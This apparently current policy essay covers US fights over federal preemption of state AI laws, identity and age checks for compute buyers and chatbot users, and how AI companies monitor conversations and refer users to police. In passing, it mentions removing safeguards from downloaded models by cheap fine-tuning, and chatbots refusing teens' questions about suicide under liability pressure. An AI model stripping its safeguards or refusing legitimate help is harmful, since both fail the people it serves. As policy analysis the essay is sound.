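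Trahan's office said the draft would override California's AB 2013 and part of another California law on watermarks for AI-generated content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Privacy campaigners have a direct interest in it because the summaries must state whether the data include personal information. Trahan's office also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call noted that the draft's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

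The line between development and use would also have been hard to draw. A state ban on chatbots encouraging self-harm, for example, would concern what users read, but a company might only be able to comply by retraining its model. The company could then argue that the state was regulating development. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court.

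The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft disastrous in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

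On 18 June Demand Progress, which had also campaigned against the earlier moratorium, sent congressional leaders a letter from more than 130 organisations, including the union SEIU, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Biological Diversity. The signatories argued that only state governments were protecting the public from AI, and that a three-year freeze would stop them while the technology was moving fastest. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) gives examples of the harms that concerned them, including chatbots that push minors towards suicide, pornographic deepfakes, and automated decisions about health and jobs. Few of these harms have much to do with how developers test frontier models for catastrophic risk.

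AI risk organisations also objected, but some of them liked more of the draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which suggests that he might accept preemption in exchange for stronger protections. ARI's Brad Carson was less willing to compromise, calling preemption a generational mistake that would turn the floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

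### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption warn of a patchwork of state laws that a company selling one product nationwide would have to follow. Obernolte told the Los Angeles Times (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*) that nobody should want 50 sets of state requirements for every product, least of all for AI.

At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that some state laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information that companies could use to do so. States may also define an AI product differently. Schruers argued that these inconsistencies burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States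 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

CCIA's chief economist also estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, because he assumes that companies would adopt AI faster and that adoption would make the economy more productive. The estimate is poor evidence for what preemption would achieve because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, it rests on the group's own assumptions.

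The same economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Demand Progress and its allies replied to this kind of argument that very few of the bills that pass regulate companies, and that legislators have deliberately kept those few consistent. Both claims can be true, because a deepfake law or a law on school chatbots adds to CCIA's total without requiring a frontier developer to file a second incident report.

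For frontier models, the evidence favours the states. Fiefia's Utah bill used the same computing threshold, revenue threshold and reporting deadline as California's SB 53. New York's legislature chose a 72-hour deadline, but a company with $500 million in revenue can easily send California its report early. The patchwork argument is more convincing for a small business that uses AI in several states, but state frontier laws hardly affect such a business.

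A better argument for federal rules is that a developer can't practically train a separate frontier model for each state. The strictest large state therefore decides how companies build models that everyone uses, and voters elsewhere have no say in its laws. The harm from a stolen model or an engineered virus would also cross state borders. Even Fiefia, who wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks.

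Many state officials want federal rules too. In September the attorneys general of more than 20 states cited the Hugging Face break-in when they asked congressional leaders for comprehensive federal regulation of AI (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026). They said their existing efforts to hold AI companies accountable under state law were not enough. Their letter supports a national law, though not necessarily one that stops states from doing more.

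### What the FRONTIER Act would take and give

After seven weeks of negotiations with critics of the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced their rules for frontier models on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, they still promised a single national standard, but they now sought to override much less state law.

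The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits for such risk, and incident reporting. Under its savings clauses, states could still enforce laws that apply to businesses generally, regulate people and companies that use AI, protect minors, and decide how their own agencies buy and use AI. Unlike the June draft, the bill has no expiry date. Fiefia objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and by that measure a permanent one is worse, even if it covers far less.

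The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as state laws the sponsors wanted to displace. If they succeeded, AI risk organisations would lose the kind of state law they had worked hardest for.

They would get stronger federal rules in exchange. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than the 15 days California allows. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53. A licensed outside body would also have to judge, at least every six months, whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, compared with $1 million per violation in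 California, so a company that published its safety framework 30 days late could owe $30 million.

State attorneys general could receive the federal incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, but a state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violation.

But the bill has gaps that should worry people whose main concern is catastrophic risk. The override has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce its own rules. According to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on audits of frontier AI, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until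 their replacements are ready.

A Commerce Department official could also raise the revenue and spending thresholds for the heavier duties, but not lower them. If the official raised them too far, a company could escape the federal audit while states remained barred from requiring one. The bill requires the thresholds to cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, but the same official would decide which developers those are. A Los Angeles Times columnist worried more generally about relying on federal oversight when the government was struggling to contain measles.

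Privacy groups would lose fewer state protections under the bill, but they would gain almost no federal ones. California could probably still require summaries of training data, because the bill overrides disclosure rules about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk. States could still require audits for discrimination in hiring, and general privacy laws would remain in force. But no federal auditor would check for biased results or leaked personal data. The bill also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would do nothing about the surveillance that campaigners on Section 702 oppose.

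The main thing a privacy group might lose to the override is state rules on incident reporting. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report whenever a model shows one user's conversations to another. The override would not affect a general data breach law, which applies to every business, but it might block this rule because the bill bars states from requiring AI developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Federal law would not require these reports either, since its list of critical incidents leaves out leaks of personal data. The state could argue that it was regulating the company as the operator of a chatbot, which the savings clauses allow. The company would reply that it was also the developer, and a judge would have to decide which argument prevails.

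The word "new" could cause another lawsuit. California might argue that SB 53 imposes no new obligation, because it was already in force when Congress acted. The sponsors' summary shows they intended to override SB 53, but some judges give little weight to such summaries when interpreting a statute.

### Would the two sides accept different trades?

Preemption could split digital rights organisations from AI risk organisations. A group that mainly fears a catastrophe may prefer one federal regulator, with auditors and the power to stop a dangerous model, over several state disclosure laws. Privacy groups depend more on the states, because the United States has no general federal privacy law. If Congress offered strict rules on frontier models in exchange for a broad ban on state AI laws, an AI risk organisation might reasonably accept while a privacy group refused.

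The June draft came closer to that offer than the FRONTIER Act does. It would have overridden California's training data law and given privacy campaigners little in return. Under the July text, AI risk groups would give up their state laws for stronger federal ones, and most privacy protections would stay in place. Privacy groups could still object to the precedent, or fear that negotiators would widen the override after agreeing on the rest.

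AI risk groups became friendlier to the bill when it changed. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "very much a step in the right direction", though he said important problems remained. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thought it was by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Trahan's office collected these remarks to promote the bill, so they are not a fair sample of opinion.

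Public Knowledge, a consumer group that has long worked on internet policy, also changed its mind. It opposed the June draft because the override would have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, it supported the bill as the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Lori Trahan's office. This suggests that an organisation outside the AI risk field can accept some preemption if Congress limits it to frontier safety.

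On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They demanded binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, compulsory independent evaluations of advanced models, and a federal floor that would let states add stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act did not then offer such a floor.

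The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and ARI all signed the letter. The main AI risk organisations would have had little reason to insist on a floor if they had been ready to trade away state powers. The letter is weaker evidence of what they would do in a final negotiation, because they could ask for everything in it without giving anything up. They would have to choose if a senator offered strong audits on condition that states stay out.

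The signatories also wrote that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and Consumer Reports were among them, although consumer groups usually campaign about harms that have already happened. The summer's incidents, which the letter cites, probably made it easier for them to sign. EFF, EPIC, the ACLU and CDT did not sign. They may have disliked the wording on existential risk, had other priorities or never received an invitation, so their absence does not show that they opposed the letter.

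EPIC's position, at least, is close to the letter's third demand. At the December debate, Butler said Congress should identify the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally. If the federal law were strong enough, he argued, courts could settle any direct contradictions through ordinary conflict preemption. In the invented example, EPIC would want Congress to adopt the 72-hour deadline nationwide, which would give companies the single standard they ask for, but at the strictest level.

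### Trahan's floor and the new Congress

On 19 November, soon after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to the same report, the new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement.

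A federal floor is easy to apply when two laws differ only in their deadlines, but harder when each law is stricter in a different way. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours but only for incidents that injure someone, while federal law allows 15 days but covers every serious incident. Congress would have to say whether a court should compare each requirement separately or each law as a whole, and who should decide. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

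A floor would also deny the industry most of what it hoped to gain, because companies would still have to follow every stricter state law on top of a demanding federal one. Schruers has said that the goal is a harmonised national approach rather than preemption itself. Trahan's floor would provide that only if states chose not to go further.

In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, Congress had passed no override. Unpassed bills expire when the old Congress ends in January, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers. Democrats will then have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has asked for minimal regulation, could veto a bill he thought too strict.

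Butler did not expect a federal AI law within a year. Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time and plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

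## Identity checks on customers and users

Identity checks make a company collect facts about other people, whereas the frontier laws that Congress may override mostly make AI developers disclose facts about themselves. Supporters of know-your-customer checks in the AI risk field want to keep dangerous tools from the few people who would misuse them. Digital rights groups object that everyone else loses some privacy too, and that somebody has to store the data. That objection is much more serious when a company checks every person who opens a chatbot than when it checks a few hundred large buyers.

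### Buyers of large computing power

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required checks on customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. Section 22604 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to operators of clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of the minimum size would need about eleven and a half days to do that much work at its theoretical maximum speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

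The operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, e-mail address, phone number and means of payment, including any card number or cryptocurrency wallet address. It would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model, log the internet address and time of each access, and be able to shut down the customer's machines. It would have had to check repeat customers before each use. An operator that broke these rules could have owed up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one.

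Operators would have had to keep "appropriate records of actions taken" for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request, without a court order. The bill did not say whether those records included card numbers and access logs, or only proof that the operator had done the check. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised an earlier version of the clause as covering all of these.

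The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said the checks would help prevent misuse by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Few companies can rent out this much computing power, so a hostile group without its own data centre would have to rent from one of them. An identity check at that point might stop the group before it built a model.

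A determined buyer could get around the check by using a front company, dividing the work among several providers or renting abroad. It could also steal or download a model instead of training one. A customer about to spend $100 million already has a contract and a bank, so the check would often give the provider little new information and would usually cause only a small loss of privacy.

EFF had objected in March 2024 that officials could demand the records too easily. The final bill partly addressed this by removing a proposed state AI agency, the Frontier Model Division, from the list of bodies that could demand the records, but the attorney general could still demand them without a judge's approval. The bill also allowed, but did not require, cloud operators to ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of a named employee's.

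A technology industry coalition also raised privacy in August 2024, complaining in a letter published by CCIA (2024) that the checks would "violate customer privacy and security". CCIA's members include large cloud providers, which would have had to pay for the checks. Anthropic also listed the checks among its remaining concerns, but thought the bill's burdens would probably be manageable if officials applied it sensibly, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The legislature left the checks out of SB 53, the law that replaced the bill.

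### The federal proposal for cloud providers

A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have reached far more people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covered any American company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. It set no minimum size and included free trials, so a student renting a small server for a personal website would have had to supply the same information as a company training a large model.

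Providers would have collected every customer's name, address, e-mail address, phone number, payment details and internet addresses. They would have had to verify the identities of only foreign customers, including foreigners who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least a quarter of it. A hacker abroad might have escaped verification by posing as an American. The department seems to have noticed this problem, because it asked the public whether the data would let providers tell foreign customers from others.

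The proposal was aimed mainly at hacking. Attackers rent American servers, use them briefly and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. Some rent through foreign resellers that keep no record of their customers, which makes it harder to find the attackers and to identify and warn victims. The department also worried about foreigners training AI models to automate attacks, and would have required cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a sufficiently capable model.

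The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that other industries already do similar checks to guard against risks such as fraud, theft and the facilitation of terrorism. But some commenters on an earlier outline of the rule thought it would fail because skilled attackers know how to avoid identity checks. If they are right, the people the rule was meant to catch would give false details, and providers would hold accurate records only on honest customers.

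Many commenters also wanted the department to help American police get records from companies that register website names, which had become harder to obtain since the GDPR took effect. The request had little to do with checking who rents a server, and the department left website registration out of its proposal. Privacy campaigners can still cite the request as evidence that police will want to use any new collection of identity records for other purposes.

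The rule was still only a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. It rested on two presidential orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI training but not his own 2021 order on verifying foreign customers.

### Verified access to cyber and biological capabilities

Developers can also run their own checks on customers before giving them a model's most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets security professionals verify their identity to get help that the company's models would otherwise refuse to give. Anthropic has a similar programme for security work, and at first offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations.

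These programmes respond to a problem that better training can't easily solve. Suppose a security tester for a group of hospitals wants to know whether an attacker could take over their drug pumps, so she asks a model to write a program that exploits a known flaw in the pumps. A criminal planning to extort the hospitals could send the same request. If the developer knows nothing about either of them, it has to help both or refuse both. Once the tester has shown who she is and where she works, the developer can help her and still refuse strangers. The same problem arises when a biologist asks how a virus evades a vaccine.

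The developer may also be able to trace an attack to an account and a real person, which might discourage some attackers. But a criminal can steal Marta's password, and Marta could use her own account to commit crimes. Verification also doesn't stop attackers from using rival models that anyone can download and run.

No American law on frontier models sets out what identity documents a developer may collect for such a programme or how long it may keep them. That depends mostly on the company's own policies, its contracts with any outside firm that checks the documents, and general privacy law. Investigators can often get the results fairly easily, because a 1986 federal law lets them use a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, to make a communications provider hand over a subscriber's name, address, payment details and connection times.

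Verified access intrudes on privacy less than checking everyone, since someone who wants help with a cover letter doesn't have to prove their identity. But it lets a private company decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Some researchers have an employer to vouch for them, but a volunteer who helps dissidents secure their phones may not, and may have good reasons not to send anyone a passport. The scheme also becomes less voluntary as developers put more capabilities behind the check. A company that at first required identification only for help with programs that break into hospital equipment could later require it for ordinary questions about network security or infectious disease.

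### Age checks for chatbots

Age verification affects more people than any other identity check, because a company can't identify children without also checking adults. Parents whose children died have made the strongest case for it. At a Senate hearing in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son into suicide, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself, made a similar allegation about a Character.AI chatbot.

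Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act that October with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would ban AI companions (chatbots that imitate a friend or partner) for anyone under 18. It would also make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office.

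To enforce the ban, companies would have to verify users' ages and recheck them periodically. The Record reported that every user would have to provide identity documents or biometric identifiers, among other options, before talking to an AI companion, while Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that all chatbots would have to verify ages. The difference matters because many adults who never use a companion ask general chatbots about their health or work. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates criticised the bill's wording as too broad because it could keep children from getting help with homework or using a company's customer service.

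The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 at the end of April 2026. This made it eligible for a full Senate vote, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is milder and has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take breaks, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. The law doesn't require companies to check users' ages. This protects adults' privacy, but companies that don't ask may not know which users are children.

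Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. CCIA (2025) had argued that the bill's definitions were vague enough to cover technical support chatbots, and that it would violate children's First Amendment right to receive information. CCIA represents companies that the bill would have regulated, but the First Amendment argument doesn't depend on their interests. A 16-year-old has a constitutional right to read about most subjects, including many that adults disapprove of.

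Children can also get around age checks by using a parent's account, borrowing an older brother's licence or downloading a model that runs without any check. Software that estimates age from a face spares most people from showing documents, but it makes mistakes near the cut-off. If a service had 100 million adult users and the software mistook 3% of them for minors, three million adults would have to upload a document or lose access.

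### The argument from anonymity

Ruth Alvarez, the invented pharmacist whose phone data a federal agency bought, can currently ask a chatbot about her cancer treatment from an account under a made-up name. The company can see her internet address, and investigators could trace it to her with some effort, but someone who steals the company's list of accounts won't find her name there. If she has to upload her driving licence, the company or its contractor can connect her name to the account from the start, and the agency would no longer need property records to work out who she was.

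Ruth may therefore decide not to ask. Digital rights groups worry about this even if no official ever looks at her file, because people who fear that someone might look learn less about illness, abuse, sexuality or their legal rights. The US Supreme Court has long protected anonymous speech, and in 1995 it struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

The Supreme Court has recently been more sympathetic to age checks. In June 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults, reasoning that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. The ruling helps supporters of the GUARD Act, though perhaps less than it seems to, because Texas was restricting material that minors had no right to see, while most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for a teenager to read.

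Stored identity documents can also leak, exposing details such as faces and dates of birth that users cannot change as they would a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The users had submitted the images to a contractor, many to appeal decisions about their age.

Identity checks shut out some people altogether. Undocumented migrants, older people who no longer drive and teenagers without a passport may have no accepted ID. A woman fleeing a violent husband may have left her papers behind, and she may need a chatbot's advice more than most people. An appeals process helps only if it accepts other evidence.

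Finally, police can reuse the records. A company might collect Ruth's licence only to check that she is over 18, but it would have to hand over the licence in response to a valid subpoena about something else, unless it had already deleted it.

Supporters of checks can reply that anonymity also protects a person trying to make a weapon, and that banks have verified their customers for decades. The comparison with banks works fairly well for a $100 million sale of computing power, but it is much weaker for chatbots, because talking to one is often more like reading a library book or confiding in a friend than moving money.

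### A few hundred buyers or every user

Human rights law offers a way to compare these cases. An interference with privacy is proportionate only if it serves a legitimate aim and helps to achieve it, no less intrusive measure would work nearly as well, and the benefit justifies the burden on the people affected.

Suppose 300 customers a year rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, and one of them is planning an attack. An identity check on all of them that catches the attacker also affects 299 others, nearly all of them companies, universities or government agencies. Now suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning attacks. A check on every user that catches all ten affects about ten million innocent people per attacker. These numbers are invented, but even if 1,000 of the chatbot's users were planning attacks, the check would affect about 100,000 innocent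 people per attacker, still far more than 299.

The two groups also risk exposing different information. A person who talks to a chatbot may reveal an illness, a religion or an affair. A company that rents a computing cluster reveals a business plan, and it can usually identify itself with a corporate address and a lawyer's phone number instead of anyone's private details.

The option of verified access is a serious objection to universal identification, even for people who put catastrophic risk first. A developer can restrict dangerous biological advice to verified laboratories without asking anyone else for a passport. The argument that preventing a pandemic justifies even ten million checks would be strong if the checks worked and nothing else did, but a person capable of making a biological weapon is also likely to be capable of buying a stolen identity.

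This reasoning works less well against age verification, because children are not rare among users. If a tenth of a chatbot's users are under 18, the company checks nine adults for every child it finds. The stronger objections are that adults must hand over personal information and that a company may be able to protect children without it. A chatbot that refuses to encourage anyone to commit suicide protects a 16-year-old without checking his age. That refusal would not stop him from becoming dependent on an AI companion, which is why Hawley wants to ban companions for minors altogether.

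The federal cloud proposal falls between these cases. Providers would have had to collect identifying information from all customers and verify it for foreign ones, and a foreigner who rents a cheap server has as much interest in privacy as an American. A computing threshold like California's would have removed most of that burden, but also much of the rule's value against hacking, since attackers can do serious damage from small servers.

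### Narrower designs

High thresholds exempt the most people from identity checks, but they miss dangerous work that needs little computing power. The main example is fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. The Assembly committee noted in 2024 that GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's total. Someone who removed the safeguards from a downloaded model would therefore fall far below SB 1047's threshold for customer checks. Lowering the threshold enough to cover that person would also subject thousands of ordinary researchers and small businesses to checks.

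Deleting identity records quickly makes the most difference where a company checks many people. The number of files it holds is roughly the number of checks per year multiplied by the years it keeps each file. A cloud provider that checked 300 buyers a year and kept their records for seven years would hold 2,100 files. A chatbot company that checked 20 million new users a year and kept their documents for seven years would hold 140 million. If it deleted each document after a day, it would hold about 55,000, so a thief would get far less. Deletion hinders investigators, who may not discover an attack until months later. They have a reasonable claim to records about buyers of huge clusters, but a company that has confirmed a user's age no longer needs a copy of their licence.

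The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency behind the cloud proposal, considered some of these protections. It left national identity numbers out of the proposal and asked whether it should require providers to follow standards for securely deleting Americans' data. Providers would have had to offer a way to help legitimate customers who failed verification. The department could also have exempted a provider from the identity rules if it found that the provider followed good practice in deterring abuse. That exemption might have let a small provider block attacks without keeping files on its customers.

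A user can prove her age to a chatbot company without revealing her name. She would show her licence once to an issuer, such as the state licensing office, which would put a digitally signed statement on her phone saying only that she is over 18. When a chatbot asked for her age, the phone would send a proof that she held such a statement. The company could check the issuer's signature but would not learn who she was. With suitable cryptography, the proof would look different each time, so two companies could not tell that they had the same customer. The issuer would not learn which sites she visited.

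This solves much of the privacy problem if the law stops companies from asking for the licence anyway. It doesn't help people who have no papers to show the issuer, and a child can still borrow an unlocked phone. It also can't replace verified access for people like Marta, because a developer needs to know more than an attacker's age to trace an attack.

California will introduce a simpler version in January 2027 under another state law, AB 1043. The person who sets up a device will enter the user's age or date of birth, and the operating system will pass an age range to apps. A parent can do this without showing a document. A teenager who sets up his own phone can lie, so the system is somewhat less accurate, but it collects much less data.

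Requiring a court order would deal with police reuse more directly. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have obtained customer records on request. A judge could instead have required some reason to suspect the customer, except in emergencies. Officials would rarely have needed an order because there were only a few hundred buyers to ask about, so the requirement would have added little work. However, a court order would not protect the records from hackers, and it would do little for people who were too afraid to open an account.

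### Child-safety groups as allies

AI risk organisations have taken clear positions on checks for buyers of computing power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored California's SB 1047 and lists know-your-customer checks among its policy priorities. In April 2024, when the bill already contained the customer checks, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and The Future Society among the bill's supporters. The committee also quoted changes requested by FLI that would have made the bill stricter on other points, such as audits.

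AI risk groups' positions on age verification are harder to establish, and can't be reliably inferred from their alliances. FLI supported SB 53 alongside several children's and parents' groups, but that law contains no age checks. Encode campaigned against federal preemption with bereaved mothers and conservative family groups. They all wanted states to remain free to regulate AI, but their joint campaign doesn't show that Encode wanted chatbots to require identity documents.

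Alliances between AI risk groups and families still lead to conflict with digital rights groups. AI risk groups have good reason to want families in a coalition, because families can describe a specific child and a specific product, which people warning about a future catastrophe cannot do. The unanimous vote on the GUARD Act shows how strongly legislators respond. But a state that keeps its power to regulate frontier models usually also keeps its power to pass age verification laws, which EFF and Fight for the Future then have to fight.

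EFF's objections go beyond identity documents. In a letter to California legislators about bills on young people's online safety, EFF (2025) argued that liability for harm would lead platforms to avoid even mildly controversial subjects, including young people's health, safety and sexuality. Proof of age without proof of identity would not resolve that objection. A chatbot company facing criminal penalties might well refuse to discuss suicide with any teenager, even one asking for help.

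An AI risk group could support the families on a rule that chatbots must respond safely to suicidal users of any age, and support EFF in opposing a rule that makes every adult upload a licence. This would risk disappointing parents who think anything short of a ban leaves children exposed. If the group said nothing about age checks, it could keep both sets of allies for longer, but legislators would then hear mostly from the parents and EFF.

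## Monitoring of conversations and computing hardware

Companies can use identity checks to learn who their customers are, but not what they do once they have access. AI developers therefore monitor conversations with their chatbots, mostly with software. Some AI risk organisations and members of Congress want AI chips to report their location, and researchers have designed ways for chips to prove what they have been computing. Monitoring conversations threatens privacy far more than monitoring chips does, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst moods.

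### From a flagged message to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company handles signs of violence on ChatGPT. Its software examines what users write and how they behave, partly with classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threats and harmless remarks. When the software flags a conversation, a trained employee reads it along with the surrounding messages. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a date. Users can appeal against a ban.

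One case in Florida went through all of these steps. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Palm Beach. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning a gun, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in the German newspaper Bild.

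*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a more doubtful case from Brazil. A farmer was accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is reasonable whether or not he is guilty, because a violent sentence can mean something different when read with the question it answered.

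OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. As Rijo points out, the company did not say which countries' police received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country.

Anthropic also runs classifiers on conversations with Claude and lets designated safety staff read those that may break its rules. Its privacy policy allows it to give users' data to the authorities when the law requires this or to protect people from harm.

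### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people, according to police. She shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then went to a school and killed a teaching assistant and five children before killing herself. OpenAI later disclosed that it had banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the shootings for "furtherance of violent activities" (The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*). It had considered telling the police but had seen no credible or imminent planning.

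About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity, and some disagreed with the decision not to, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police contact can cause. In September, new lawsuits alleged that the company's global affairs team, which handles its political relations, had overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this, Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. British Columbia sued the company in California the same month, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

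OpenAI now says it would report the account, though it has not necessarily abandoned its original reasoning. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible and would make the report if it found the same account today (O'Leary, 2026). The ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

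The Logic reported that Canadian ministers told OpenAI to change its procedures quickly or face legislation, which they planned to include in two bills on privacy and online harms. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued for a different remedy in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). Solomon also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed to apply the new criteria to conversations the company had flagged in the past. OpenAI would not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). If OpenAI does apply them, police could contact people months after they wrote messages the company had judged too vague to report, even if they have written nothing since.

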